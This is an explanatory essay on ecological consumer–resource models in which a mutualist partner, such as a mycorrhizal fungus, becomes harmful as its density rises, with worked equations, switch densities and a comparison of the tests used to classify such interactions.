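# Consumer–resource models in which a mutualism turns into parasitism as a partner grows more numerous

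## Two populations that consume what the other supplies

A mutualism is an interaction between two species from which both gain. Often each species lives partly on something the other provides, so ecologists can describe the pair with the mathematics they already use for predators and prey. In a consumer–resource model of this kind, one population grows by using something that another population, or the environment, supplies. In these models, a partner that helps while it is scarce can become a burden when it is abundant, even if nothing else about either species has changed.

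Plants and the mycorrhizal fungi that colonize their roots are an example. More than 90 percent of plant species associate with such fungi, according to Vannette and Hunter in *Mycorrhizal abundance affects the expression of plant resistance traits and herbivore performance*. The plant feeds the fungus sugars from photosynthesis, and the fungus passes the plant phosphorus and other nutrients from the soil. A little fungus helps a plant that is short of phosphorus. As the fungus grows more abundant, additional fungus eventually brings in less extra phosphorus but still draws carbon from the roots, so a heavily colonized plant can end up smaller than one with no fungus.

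Gange and Ayres (1999), in *On the relation between arbuscular mycorrhizal colonization and plant 'benefit'*, drew this as a curve of plant "benefit" against the share of root length that contains arbuscules, the structures in which the exchange takes place. They defined benefit as the percentage by which a plant does better or worse than the average plant grown without the fungus. The curve rises from zero, flattens and then falls, and it can drop below zero. In one of their illustrations, it peaks at about 37 percent colonization. If an experimenter used a fungicide to reduce a field plant's colonization from 60 percent to 10, its growth might not change, because the plant can get the same benefit at two levels on opposite sides of the peak. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the fungus has no effect.

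At 60 percent colonization in that illustration, the plant still does better than it would without the fungus, so the *net effect* of the fungus (benefit minus cost) is positive. But the plant would do better still with somewhat less fungus, so the *marginal effect*, the change that one more unit of fungus brings, is already negative. The marginal effect switches sign at the top of the hump, before the net effect does so where the curve crosses zero. A *switch density* is the partner density at which an effect turns from positive to negative, so its value depends on whether it refers to the net or the marginal effect.

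The curve describes single plants, but population models need the effect on a whole population's growth. Getting from one to the other takes an assumption. In *Variation in the outcome of population interactions*, Hernandez and Barradas (2003) explicitly assume for their own model that average values can stand in for the individuals. Not every plant follows the hump-shaped curve. When Vannette and Hunter grew milkweed with rising amounts of a two-fungus mix, above-ground biomass went up. This result is only weak evidence against the curve, because the amount of fungus in the roots did not track the amount in the soil.

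### The vocabulary of the models

*Density* is the number or biomass of a population in a given area or system. A population's *per-capita growth rate* is its rate of change divided by its size, so a stand of 200 plants that gains 10 in a year has a per-capita growth rate of 0.05 per year. A *facultative* mutualist can persist without its partner, while an *obligate* mutualist dies out. The density at which a facultative mutualist settles when alone is its *solo density*, which many papers call the carrying capacity.

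Ecologists describe an interaction between two species with a pair of signs, one for the effect on each. Mutualism is (+ +) because both species gain. Predation and parasitism are (+ −) because one gains at the other's expense, and competition is (− −) because both lose. Hernandez and Barradas give a species a plus if its density settles higher with the partner present than it does alone, and a minus if it settles lower. Other ecologists look at how a species' growth responds to a small change in its partner's density near equilibrium, and the two methods can give different signs.

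A *functional response*, a term from the study of predators, is the relation between how much of a resource is available and how much each consumer takes in. In the form relevant here, intake rises with supply and then levels off, because a consumer needs time to handle each item and eventually has enough. A plant's gain from its fungi levels off in a similar way as the fungi multiply, but its loss need not, since every additional fungus consumes sugar.

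### Two-way and one-way exchange

The fungus lives on the plant's sugar and the plant takes up the fungus's phosphorus, so each is both a consumer and a source of food or nutrients. Holland and DeAngelis (2010), in *A consumer–resource approach to the density-dependent population dynamics of mutualism*, call this a bi-directional mutualism; *two-way exchange* is plainer. Their examples include reef corals, which live on what their resident algae produce by photosynthesis and supply the algae with nitrogen and other nutrients. They also include ants that farm fungus, which eat the fungus and bring it leaves to feed on.

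In a *one-way exchange* ("uni-directional" in the paper), only one species supplies a resource, and its partner provides a service in return. Plants provide nectar, and the animals that drink it carry the plants' pollen. Lycaenid caterpillars secrete food for ants, and the ants protect them from parasitoids, insects whose larvae would kill the caterpillars.

In a two-way exchange, either species can overexploit the other, that is, become so abundant and consume so much that the other declines towards extinction. In a one-way exchange, only the consumer can do this. A plant cannot overexploit its pollinator, because the pollinator supplies no resource for the plant to consume. Providing a service still has drawbacks. An ant that guards caterpillars, for instance, has less time to forage. Holland and DeAngelis argue that a drawback of this sort only alters the ant's functional response and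 needs no separate term in the growth equation. That seems right for lost foraging time, but it is less convincing for a service that injures the provider, such as fighting off enemies, where the losses could grow with the number of caterpillars to guard.

The classification goes back to a 2005 chapter by Holland and three colleagues. It also has a class for mutualisms that work through a third species, which the 2010 models leave out. For example, cleaner fish help larger fish by eating their parasites.

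### From fixed signs to consumption and supply

In the earliest models, a partner's effect could not change from positive to negative. Hale and Valdovinos (2021) recount in *Ecological theory of mutualism* that in 1935 G. F. Gause and A. A. Witt took the standard equations for competition and replaced the negative interaction coefficients with positive ones. Each additional partner then adds the same benefit, however many are already present. If the benefits are weak, two facultative populations reach a stable equilibrium. If the benefits are strong, both grow without limit, a result that Robert May later called a "silly solution". Work on the subject then stopped for nearly 40 years, until the 1970s, when Vandermeer and Boucher distinguished facultative from obligate partners and found that two obligate partners with strong benefits die out below a threshold density and grow without limit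 above it. Later models, including Wright's in 1989, let the benefit level off as partners multiply, because consumers need time to handle what they consume. This prevented unlimited growth, but an additional partner still had a positive effect at every density, even if that effect could approach zero.

Harm at high density first appeared in models where the partner had a harmful effect as well as a beneficial one. In 1998 Hernandez replaced the constant interaction coefficient with a function of the partner's density that can fall from positive to negative. Hernandez (2008), in *Spatiotemporal dynamics in variable population interactions with density-dependent interaction coefficients*, uses the simplest version, in which each partner contributes *b* − *cN*, where *N* is the partner's density and *b* and *c* are positive constants. The partners' total contribution is then proportional to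 (*b* − *cN*)*N*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, values that Hernandez and Barradas use in one of their plots, the net effect stays positive until partner density reaches 4, but the marginal effect of adding partners turns negative once density passes 2.

Holland, DeAngelis and Bronstein (2002), in *Population Dynamics and Mutualism*, plotted benefit and cost as separate curves against the partner's density. The net effect is the benefit minus the cost. If both curves level off, with the cost at a lower level, the net effect levels off too. If the benefit levels off while the cost rises linearly, the net effect rises to a peak and then falls. They give the example of ants that defend a plant and eat the food it produces for them. Beyond some colony size, additional ants deter no more herbivores but still eat. Holland and colleagues suspected that net effects that level off without falling are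 the most common in nature, and they listed plants and mycorrhizal fungi as a possible case of the rise and fall. They also warned against calling the decline past the peak antagonism, because the partner's net effect there is still positive.

In this approach the units of benefit and cost varied with the system under study, which made it hard to compare one mutualism with another or with predation. The consumer–resource papers used a common measure, the resources that each species takes in and gives up. Holland and DeAngelis (2009), in *Consumer-resource theory predicts dynamic transitions between outcomes of interspecific interactions*, obtained mutualism, exploitation and competition from the same simple models by changing only the parameter values. Their 2010 paper focused on mutualism and gave two-way and one-way exchange their own growth equations, with one term for what a species consumes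 and another for what it supplies.

From most starting densities, both populations in the 2010 models settle at densities higher than they would reach alone. But if one species starts out abundant and the other scarce, the abundant species can drive the scarce one to extinction, because the scarce species' gain levels off as its partner becomes more abundant and its loss does not. This overexploitation can raise the abundant species' numbers for a while. If that species is facultative, it then falls back to the density it would reach alone, which is lower than its density with a living partner. If it is obligate, it dies out too.

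How much of this was new is debatable. Holland and DeAngelis wrote that theory had largely failed to address the shift from mutualism to parasitism, yet Hernandez's 1998 model already allowed for it, and their 2010 paper does not cite that work. Hale and Valdovinos write that researchers in the field keep neglecting and rediscovering earlier results, and this looks like an example. The consumer–resource papers did add a mechanism. Hernandez chose a coefficient that would change sign, whereas Holland and DeAngelis derived the change from what each species eats and what it gives up. They did not claim that their model was realistic in particular cases, and they thought it unlikely that fruit-eating animals would ever drive a plant population extinct, although their equations allow it.

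### More partners or a changed environment

A partner can become harmful because it grows more numerous, or because conditions change while its density stays the same. Gange and Ayres drew curves that separate these causes. More fungus moves a plant along one curve. More phosphorus in the soil, or less light, moves the plant to a different curve, where the benefit peaks at a lower colonization and the net effect is negative over a wider range. A plant with a third of its roots colonized could benefit from its fungus in poor soil but be harmed by it in rich soil, where it can get phosphorus without help.

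Hernandez and Barradas call variation within one environment "homo-environmental" and variation between environments "allo-environmental". Their examples include animals and algae that grow on the surface of a host such as a crab. They camouflage the crab, and a thicker covering hides it better but also damages its surface and slows it down. At some point the damage can outweigh the protection, so the outcome depends on the partner's density. Ants guard aphids and drink the sugary honeydew the aphids excrete, but the outcome of this interaction varies with the environment. The aphids gain less from the guard where predators are few. Where the host plant's sap is poor, the honeydew is poor too, and the ants may eat the aphids.

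Population density can also reverse the roles of predator and prey. At Malgas Island in South Africa, rock lobsters eat whelks. Marcus Island, four kilometres away, had no lobsters and many whelks, though Hernandez and Barradas describe its environmental conditions as the same. When researchers moved a thousand lobsters there, the whelks overwhelmed them and ate them all within a week. Something similar can happen in the models. With every parameter held fixed, a pair of species may have more than one stable state, with interactions of different signs, and the starting densities determine which state the pair reaches.

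In the field the two causes are hard to separate, because a change in the environment often changes the partner's numbers as well. Gange and Ayres point out that rich soil and poor light both reduce colonization. A plant on fertilized ground may therefore carry less fungus and still benefit less from the exchange, and anyone who looked only at the amount of fungus would get the effect of density backwards. The cause also affects the remedy. If the partner has simply become too numerous, returning it to its old density restores the benefit, but if the environment has changed, that density may no longer be safe and the switch density has to be found again.

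People supply AI systems with electricity, hardware and data, and AI systems supply people with many kinds of work. Could AI systems become so numerous that their net effect on people turns negative, and can a model built for plants and fungi help find the number at which this would happen?

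## Writing the growth equations

Finding the density at which a partner starts to do harm requires an equation for how fast each population grows. Most of the work is listing what each population consumes, what it supplies, and what it gives up to supply it. A plant that supplies sugar to mycorrhizal fungi loses the growth it could have built from that sugar, and the fungus loses phosphorus it could have used itself.

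The list determines whether the exchange is two-way or one-way, and similar species can differ. Holland and DeAngelis classify endophytes (fungi that live inside plant tissue), unlike mycorrhizal fungi, as partners in a one-way exchange, because the endophyte takes carbon and gives protection in return. Ants that guard a plant and eat its nectar are also in a one-way exchange, but the exchange is two-way if the ants' debris supplies the plant with nitrogen. In some partnerships neither species supplies a resource. *Mutualisms*, a chapter of an online ecology textbook, describes how moray eels hunt inside reef crevices while groupers wait outside for the prey that escapes. The equations below do not fit that pair, because neither fish consumes anything the other produces.

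### The two-way equation

A population's per-capita growth rate is its own growth, plus the benefit from its partner, minus the cost of supplying the partner, minus self-limitation (the slowing of growth as its own numbers rise). Holland and DeAngelis turned this into specific equations by adapting a predator–prey model that Rosenzweig and MacArthur published in 1963. If M₁ and M₂ are the two densities, population 1 changes at the rate

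dM₁/dt = M₁ [ r₁ + c₁a₁₂M₂/(h₂ + M₂) − q₁b₁M₂/(e₁ + M₁) − d₁M₁ ]

and population 2 follows the mirror image:

dM₂/dt = M₂ [ r₂ + c₂a₂₁M₁/(h₁ + M₁) − q₂b₂M₁/(e₂ + M₂) − d₂M₂ ]

The expression in brackets is the per-capita growth rate, with its four terms in the order just given. The table lists the values Holland and DeAngelis used for two facultative partners, which are the same for both populations.

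| Symbol | Meaning in the equation for M₁ | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | per-capita growth rate when alone and scarce | per unit of time | 0.3 |
| a₁₂ | the most that one unit of M₁ can take in of what M₂ supplies | resource per unit of M₁ per unit of time | 0.6 |
| c₁ | growth gained from each unit of resource taken in | M₁ per unit of resource | 1 |
| h₂ | density of M₂ at which intake reaches half its maximum | density of M₂ | 0.3 |
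| b₁ | the most that one unit of M₂ can draw from M₁ | resource per unit of M₂ per unit of time | 0.2 |
| q₁ | growth lost for each unit of resource supplied | M₁ per unit of resource | 1 |
| e₁ | density of M₁ at which each unit of M₂ draws half that maximum | density of M₁ | 0.3 |
| d₁ | drop in per-capita growth rate for each further unit of M₁ | per unit of density per unit of time | 0.01 |

Without a partner, the per-capita growth rate is r₁ − d₁M₁, which reaches zero at r₁/d₁, so the solo density here is 30. An obligate species has an r of zero or less. Holland and DeAngelis chose zero, so a lone population dies out slowly, falling from 30 to about 1 after 100 units of time. They also raised *a* from 0.6 to 0.9 for obligate species in two-way exchanges. Their facultative and obligate cases therefore differ in two parameters, and not every difference in outcome can be attributed to obligacy.

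The units of each term need checking. *Consumer-resource Interactions*, another chapter of the textbook, does this for predators and prey. Every term in the bracket must be a rate per unit of time. Since h₂ and M₂ are added, they need the same unit, and so do e₁ and M₁. The two populations can have different units, but then the cost coefficient has to convert between them. If an ecologist records plants in grams and fungus in metres of thread, q₁b₁ is in grams of plant per metre of fungus per day. Putting a daily benefit into an equation with yearly growth rates would understate the partner's benefit by a factor of 365.

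The factors in c₁a₁₂ and q₁b₁ affect growth only as products, so the code in *Mutualisms* merges each product into one number. Keeping the factors separate is useful for measurement, because one experiment can track how much sugar leaves the roots and another can measure how much growth the plant could have gained from that sugar.

Other versions of the equations use the same letters differently. In the text of *Mutualisms*, a population alone grows as r₁M₁(1 − d₁M₁), which gives a solo density of 1/d₁. With the values in the table, that would be 100 instead of 30. The chapter's code uses r₁ − d₁M₁. Both forms give the same answer in the chapter's example because it sets r₁ to 1.

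### Why the benefit levels off and the cost does not

The benefit term contains the fraction M₂/(h₂ + M₂), which approaches 1 as M₂ grows, so the benefit can never exceed c₁a₁₂. Holland and DeAngelis borrowed this curve from work on predators. Revilla (2013), in *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms*, objected that they had substituted the partner's density for the resource it supplies without giving a mechanism to justify this. He also asked what the "handling time" of a plant that uses a pollinator could possibly be.

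For pollination he supplied an answer. Suppose each plant opens α flowers a day, unvisited flowers wither at rate ω, and each pollinator visits flowers at rate β. A visit uses a flower up. Flowers come and go much faster than plants or pollinators do, so the number of open flowers soon settles at αM₁/(ω + βM₂). Multiplying by the visiting rate βM₂ and dividing by the number of plants gives the visited flowers per plant per day:

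αM₂/(ω/β + M₂)

This is the same curve, with parameters that could be measured in the field. The ceiling is the rate at which a plant opens flowers, and the half-saturation density is the withering rate divided by the visiting rate. The plant's handling time is 1/α, the average time it takes to make a new flower. Extra pollinators eventually add nothing because the plant has no more flowers for them to visit. In Revilla's derivation for two-way exchange, the benefit rises linearly with the provider's density, so the levelling-off in the two-way equation remains an assumption about how much a consumer can absorb.

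Each unit of M₂ draws b₁M₁/(e₁ + M₁) from population 1, an amount that levels off at b₁ when M₁ is plentiful. The whole partner population therefore draws b₁M₁M₂/(e₁ + M₁). Dividing this total by M₁ gives the loss per unit of M₁, b₁M₂/(e₁ + M₁), and multiplying by q₁ converts that loss into lost growth.

M₂ appears in the cost only as a multiplier, so for a fixed M₁, the cost rises in proportion to partner density. The benefit has a fixed ceiling, so as long as q₁b₁ is above zero, the cost exceeds the benefit beyond some partner density.

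Hale and Valdovinos describe the costs in this model as saturating, in the sense that what each partner takes levels off as its supplier becomes more abundant. The supplier's cost still rises without limit as partners become more abundant.

### Benefit and cost in numbers

When population 1 is at its solo density of 30, its own growth (0.3) and its self-limitation (0.01 × 30) cancel, so its per-capita growth rate equals the partner's net effect.

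| M₂ | Benefit to M₁ | Cost to M₁ | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.007 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0.566 | 0.033 | 0.533 |
| 30 | 0.594 | 0.198 | 0.396 |
| 90 | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.004 |
| 120 | 0.599 | 0.792 | −0.194 |

At M₂ = 5, the benefit is 94 percent of its ceiling. Going from 5 partners to 90 adds 0.03 to the benefit and 0.56 to the cost. The marginal effect turns negative at about 5 partners, but the net effect stays positive until M₂ is just above 90. With 120 partners, population 1 shrinks at a rate of about 19 percent per unit of time.

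These numbers do not describe any real species, and the units of density and time are arbitrary. The benefit flattens so early because Holland and DeAngelis set h₂ to 0.3, which means a partner at 1 percent of its solo density already provides half the maximum benefit. If h₂ were 30, the benefit at M₂ = 30 would be 0.3 and the net effect about 0.1, a quarter of the value in the table.

The cost per unit of M₁ also depends on the size of population 1. Suppose M₂ stays at 30 while population 1 becomes rarer. The benefit stays at 0.594 per unit of M₁, because it depends only on M₂, but the cost rises from 0.198 when M₁ is 30 to 0.583 when it is 10, 1.82 when it is 3 and 4.62 when it is 1. The same 30 partners that help a population of 30 therefore severely harm a population of 3. Each partner's consumption falls only from 0.198 to 0.154 per unit of time as M₁ drops from 30 to 1, so a single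 unit of M₁ has to supply most of what 30 units supplied together.

So a population under heavy use can gain from having more of its own kind. In *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism*, Mian, Billiard and colleagues (2025) treat the 2010 equations as one case of a general form, in which each population's per-capita growth rate is some function of both densities. They ask how that rate responds to a small increase in either density, which for the partner's density is the marginal effect. They note that in the 2010 model, competition within a population weakens as the partner becomes more abundant. In the running example, one more unit of M₁ lowers the per-capita growth rate by 0.01 through crowding but raises it by spreading the loss to the partner over more individuals. At M₁ = 30, the second effect is larger once M₂ passes about 46. Ecologists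 call it an Allee effect when a population's per-capita growth rate rises with its own numbers at low density.

### Does the exchange balance?

Each resource should appear twice, as a loss to the population that supplies it and as a gain to the population that consumes it. Martignoni, Garnier and colleagues (2025) write their host and microbe equations this way in *Towards a theory of microbially-mediated invasion encompassing parasitism and mutualism*. The transfer from host to microbe has a minus sign in the host's equation and a plus sign in the microbe's, and each equation has its own factor for converting the transfer into growth.

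In the running example with both densities at 30, supplying the partner reduces population 1's growth by about 5.9 units per unit of time, and what population 2 receives increases its growth by about 17.8. *Consumer-resource Interactions* points out that a predator always gains less than its prey loses when both are measured in the same units, such as grams. In a mutualism, the gain can exceed the loss if each partner gives away something it has in surplus. A plant that is short of phosphorus may have sugar it cannot turn into growth, so giving some away reduces its growth very little. Holland and DeAngelis checked their results over a wide range of parameter values, but only values for which the benefit function exceeded the cost function. Because the parameters assume that each partner loses little growth by giving, anyone who applies the equations elsewhere has to check whether that is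 true.

### The one-way equation

For a one-way exchange, the equation for M₁, the supplier of the resource, keeps its form. The benefit term now stands for a service such as pollination. The equation for M₂ loses its cost term:

dM₂/dt = M₂ [ r₂ + c₂a₂₁M₁/(h₁ + M₁) − d₂M₂ ]

Setting q₂ to zero in the two-way equations has the same effect. If M₁ is a plant and M₂ its pollinator, the benefits and costs in the table still apply to the plant, and 120 pollinators are still too many for 30 plants. But the net effect of 120 plants on 30 pollinators changes from −0.194 in the two-way version to +0.599 in the one-way version, and adding more plants can never make it negative.

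In the text of *Mutualisms*, *a* is the rate at which a fruit-eating animal consumes the plant's fruit, which is a cost to the plant. A comment in the chapter's code equates *a* with a₁₂, but a₁₂ multiplies the plant's benefit, and B₁ multiplies its cost. A reader who followed the comment would calculate that the animal turns fruit into new animals with an efficiency of 0.63, instead of the 0.83 that the equations give.

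### Mistakes that change the answer

Modelers can easily count a cost twice. Suppose an experimenter grows plants with and without fungus and finds that the fungus adds 0.396 to their per-capita growth rate. That figure is a net effect, because it already includes the fungus's cost to the plants. Entering it as the benefit and then subtracting the cost of 0.198 would halve the fungus's apparent value. Adding a separate cost term for a guarding ant's lost foraging time would be the same mistake.

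Another mistake is to include a loss from supplying resources in a service provider's growth equation. With b₂ = 0.2 and q₂ = 1 in a pollinator's equation, 120 plants would reduce the per-capita growth of 30 pollinators by 0.792, although the plants eat nothing the pollinators make. The model would then predict that abundant flowers can wipe out the insects that feed on them.

*Coexistence of coinvading species with mutualism and competition* makes the opposite omission. It describes its mutualisms as two-way exchanges and cites Holland and DeAngelis, but its growth equations include a benefit that levels off and no cost of supply. That may be a fair simplification for studying whether invading species can coexist, but it rules out parasitism, because a mutualist in those equations helps its partner at every density.

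Without self-limitation, the model has the same runaway growth as the earliest models. The ceiling on the benefit does not prevent this because it limits the per-capita growth rate, not the population. If d is zero and both populations are large and equal, each has a per-capita growth rate of about 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.7, however large they become. The cost does not stop them either, because it depends on the number of partners per supplier, which stays the same while both grow together. With d at 0.01, growth from equal densities stops at about 70.

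## Deciding when a partner has become a parasite

In the running example, both populations stop growing at a density of about 70, more than twice the 30 that each reaches alone. Yet adding one more unit of either would lower the other's growth rate. Ecologists have used three comparisons to decide whether such partners are mutualists or parasites, and the answer depends on which one they choose.

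### Three tests

The *solo-density test* compares the density at which a population settles with its partner to the density at which it settles alone. If the population is denser with the partner, the partner is a mutualist. Hernandez and Barradas assign their plus and minus signs this way, and Holland and DeAngelis make the same comparison in their 2010 paper when they describe coexistence as mutualistic. *Coevolutionary transitions from antagonism to mutualism explained by the Co-Opted Antagonist Hypothesis* appears to use this test too, since it classifies an interaction as mutualism once the plant's equilibrium density exceeds one in scaled units.

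The *net-effect test* compares benefit with cost at current population densities. *Functioning of mycorrhizal associations along the mutualism-parasitism continuum* suggests this standard for mycorrhizal fungi, which might count as parasites when the net cost of the association exceeds its net benefits.

The *marginal test* uses only the sign of the marginal effect. Mian and colleagues (*Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*, 2026) base their definitions on it. They call the interaction strict mutualism at a given pair of densities if a small increase in either population would raise the other's per-capita growth rate, and parasitism if a small increase in at least one of them would lower the other's rate. They call a whole system mutualistic if each population has some range of densities in which more of the partner would help it, even if the two ranges do not overlap.

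It is less clear which test Holland and DeAngelis used in their 2009 paper, which derived mutualism, exploitation and competition from the same equations. In the abstract, they assign pairs of signs such as (+ −) and (− 0) to coexisting species but don't define the signs. They more likely meant the solo-density test, because they used it a year later.

### Where the solo-density and net-effect tests agree

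Once both populations have settled, these two tests always give the same answer in the running example. At equilibrium the per-capita growth rate of population 1 is zero, so r₁ plus the net effect must equal d₁M₁. Dividing by d₁ gives

M₁ = r₁/d₁ + (net effect)/d₁

The first term is the solo density, so population 1 settles above its solo density if the net effect is positive and below it if negative. Setting both growth rates to zero gives the coexistence point, where the net effect is 0.398 and the density is 30 + 0.398/0.01 = 69.8. The sign of the net effect matches the direction of the change in density for any facultative population whose per-capita growth, when alone, falls steadily as it becomes denser, so the match does not depend on these particular curves.

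The solo-density test applies to the density at which a population settles. Before then, its density can be misleading about the partner's current effect. When M₁ is 20 and M₂ is 30, population 1 is below its solo density, but the partner's net effect on it is about +0.30, so the partner is speeding its recovery. When M₁ is 40 and M₂ is 130, population 1 is above its solo density, but the net effect is about −0.05.

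The test is also very lenient towards the partners of obligate species. An obligate species has a density of zero when alone, so any partner it can survive with will pass the test, however much that partner takes.

### The two switch densities

The net effect of population 2 on population 1 is c₁a₁₂M₂/(h₂ + M₂) − q₁b₁M₂/(e₁ + M₁). Both terms contain M₂ as a factor. Dividing by it and setting the benefit equal to the cost leaves c₁a₁₂/(h₂ + M₂) = q₁b₁/(e₁ + M₁), so the net effect changes sign at

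M₂ = (c₁a₁₂/q₁b₁)(e₁ + M₁) − h₂

For the marginal effect, M₁ stays fixed and the slopes matter. The benefit rises with slope c₁a₁₂h₂/(h₂ + M₂)², which shrinks as partners accumulate. The cost rises with the constant slope q₁b₁/(e₁ + M₁). They are equal at

M₂ = √[c₁a₁₂h₂(e₁ + M₁)/(q₁b₁)] − h₂

With the running parameters, c₁a₁₂/q₁b₁ is 3. If M₁ is 30, the net effect changes sign at 3 × 30.3 − 0.3 = 90.6 and the marginal effect at √27.27 − 0.3 = 4.9. Both switch densities rise with the number of suppliers who share the loss:

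| M₁ | Marginal effect turns negative at M₂ = | Net effect turns negative at M₂ = |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 30.6 |
| 30 | 4.9 | 90.6 |
| 69.8 | 7.6 | 210 |

The net switch density, above which the supplier would do better with no partners, is roughly three partners for every unit of M₁. The marginal switch density, above which the supplier would do better with fewer partners, grows only with the square root of M₁. When the supplier population is four times as large, the net switch density is therefore four times as high, but the marginal one is only about twice as high.

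The marginal effect always turns negative before the net effect does, because the net effect starts at zero and its slope only falls. The gap between the two switches depends heavily on h₂. If h₂ were 30 instead of 0.3, then with M₁ at 30 the marginal effect would turn negative at about 22 and the net effect at about 61.

At the coexistence point, M₂ is 69.8, between the two switch densities in the last row. The partner raises population 1's per-capita growth by 0.398 in total, but one more unit of it would lower that growth by 0.0028. The parameters are the same for both populations, so population 1 has the same effects on its partner.

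By the solo-density test, the pair is (+ +), a mutualism. The marginal effects are (− −), which is competition in the traditional notation and parasitism in Mian and colleagues' terms. The pair meets their strict definition of mutualism, in which both marginal effects are positive, only when both densities are below 0.6, or 2 percent of solo density. The system as a whole still meets their broader definition, because each population has a range in which more of the other would help it.

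Hale and Valdovinos call stable coexistence mutualistic if both species are denser than they would be alone, or if adding some of one species at equilibrium would let the other grow. In the running example the second condition is redundant, because a partner with a positive marginal effect also has a positive net effect and so already meets the first condition.

### A plant and its fungus in poor and rich soil

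The clearest comparison of the tests comes from Neuhauser and Fargione (2004), in *A mutualism–parasitism continuum model and its application to plant–mycorrhizae interactions*. They took the standard predator–prey equations and let the predator raise the number of prey that the environment can support. With M₁ as the plant and M₂ as the fungus, both in units of biomass, the equations are

dM₁/dt = r₁M₁[1 − M₁/(K₁ + γM₂)] − aM₁M₂

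dM₂/dt = bM₁M₂ − dM₂(1 + eM₂)

K₁ is the plant's solo density. Each unit of fungus makes room for γ more units of plant and lowers the plant's per-capita growth rate by *a*. The fungus grows in proportion to *b* when plants are available, dies at rate *d*, and interferes with itself through *e*. (The letters *a*, *b*, *d* and *e* do not have the meanings they had in the running example.)

As in the two-way equation, the harm to each plant rises linearly with the amount of fungus and the benefit levels off, though the reason it levels off is different. The fungus helps only by relieving crowding among the plants, and it cannot relieve more crowding than there is. Plants in a very sparse stand are barely crowded, so the fungus harms them and gives them almost no benefit.

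Suppose someone holds the fungus at a fixed density and waits for the plant to settle. Setting the plant's growth to zero gives

M₁ = (K₁ + γM₂)(1 − aM₂/r₁)

The first factor grows with the fungus and the second shrinks. Subtracting K₁ gives the plant's gain over its solo density:

M₁ − K₁ = (aγ/r₁) M₂ (r₁/a − K₁/γ − M₂)

The plant's gain is zero when there is no fungus and again when the fungal density M₂ reaches r₁/a − K₁/γ. Above that density, the plant settles at a lower density than it would alone. Between the two zero points the gain follows a parabola, so it is greatest exactly halfway, where the marginal effect of more fungus changes from positive to negative.

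This example uses r₁ = 1, *a* = 0.01 and γ = 1, values chosen for easy arithmetic. In poor soil, with K₁ = 50, the plant peaks at 56.25 when fungal density is 25, and the gain disappears when fungal density reaches 50. In richer soil, with K₁ = 90, the plant peaks at only 90.25 when fungal density is 5, and the gain disappears when fungal density reaches 10. A fungal density of 20 would raise the plant from 50 to 56 in the poor soil and lower it from 90 to 88 in the rich soil.

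The first unit of fungus lets the soil support one more unit of plant, an increase of 2 percent where the soil supports 50 but only 1.1 percent where it supports 90. In both soils it also reduces the plant's growth rate by 1 percent. The benefit and the harm cancel where the soil supports 100 units (K₁ = 100), and in any richer soil the fungus is harmful from the start. Neuhauser and Fargione state this condition as K₁ > γr₁/*a*.

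In the full model, the density of the fungus varies. Richer soil lowers the switch densities. It also supports more plants, which support more fungus, so the fungus's density rises above the switch densities. The table adds a fungus with *d*/*b* = 40 and *e* = 0.02, values also chosen for illustration.

| Plant's solo density | Fungus settles at | Plant settles at | Marginal effect turns negative at | Plant's gain disappears at |
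|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 56 | 25 | 50 |
| 60 | 29 | 63 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 44 | 75 | 5 | 10 |

The fungus is a mutualist by every test in the poorest soil and a parasite by every test in the richest. In between, the plant is better off with the fungus than without it, but would do even better with less of it. With these values, the marginal effect turns negative once the soil can support about 53 units of plant without the fungus, and the net effect turns negative at about 67. Neuhauser and Fargione found that the marginal effect always turns negative first as fertility rises.

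The plant's density rises with fertility throughout the table, with no abrupt change at either point. The rise is slower than it would be without the fungus. Wang, DeAngelis and Holland (2011), in *Uni-directional consumer-resource theory characterizing transitions of interaction outcomes*, likewise found that outcomes in one-way exchanges change smoothly as parameters or starting densities change. The label can therefore change near a boundary even when the populations barely change.

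The increase of the fungus in rich soil is the doubtful part of this account. Gange and Ayres noted that fertile soil reduces colonization, but in the table the fungus increases even relative to the plant, from 0.36 to 0.58 units per unit of plant. Neuhauser and Fargione acknowledge that the plant in their model cannot control how much it gives the fungus, and that adding such control could keep the interaction mutualistic as fertility rises. This objection does not affect the argument about the first unit of fungus, which does not depend on how much fungus the soil ends up with.

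### Better partners that fail the marginal test

Increasing the benefit a partner provides can make it fail the marginal test. If γ rises from 1 to 10 in the poor soil, each unit of fungus makes room for ten units of plant, and the plant settles at about 110 instead of 56. The additional plants feed more fungus, which settles at 88, well above the 47.5 at which its marginal effect turns negative. By the marginal test the fungus is then a parasite, although the plant is more than twice as dense as it would be alone.

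Neuhauser and Fargione found that, by this test, an interaction can go from parasitic to mutualistic and back to parasitic as γ increases. When γ is very large, the plant is no longer short of room, and only the fungus's consumption limits its growth. By the solo-density test, more benefit always makes the interaction more mutualistic. Anyone comparing two fungi by their marginal effects alone could therefore pick the worse one.

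### Labels for species and labels for outcomes

Neuhauser and Fargione also considered a plant with two fungi, a "mutualist" that can increase the plant's carrying capacity and a "cheater" that takes carbon and gives nothing in return. If the mutualist grows faster but the cheater competes better, fertile soil favours the cheater. In one of their examples, the mutualist keeps out a rare cheater when the plant's density is 2 when it grows alone, the two fungi coexist when that density is 3, and the cheater replaces the mutualist when it is 20.

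In Neuhauser and Fargione's figures, the plant does slightly better after the cheater takes over, which complicates the idea that this takeover is a second way for fertility to turn mutualism into parasitism. At a solo density of 20, the plant settles at 2.45 with only the mutualist and at 2.67 with only the cheater, so both fungi are severe parasites by the solo-density test. The "mutualist" is a fungus that can help the plant, but in this soil it has become far too abundant to do so. The prediction that fertile soil favours the cheater also depends on the mutualist growing faster. If the cheater grew faster, fertile soil would favour the mutualist, and Neuhauser and Fargione regarded the actual relation between a fungus's growth and its benefit to plants as an open question.

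Mian and colleagues plot the model as an example of facultative mutualism, with parameters that match Hale and Valdovinos's rewritten fungus equation. In that version the fungus can live alone, whereas in the original it dies out without the plant. With the plotted values, the rewritten equations give the plant a density of 0.44 where the two coexist, compared with 2 when it lives alone. By all three tests, the fungus is a parasite at that point. The system still meets Mian and colleagues' broad definition of mutualism, because the fungus would help the plant at other densities. Their definition is useful for sorting equations by what they allow, but not for deciding whether a particular population is better off with its partner.

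### Matching the test to the decision

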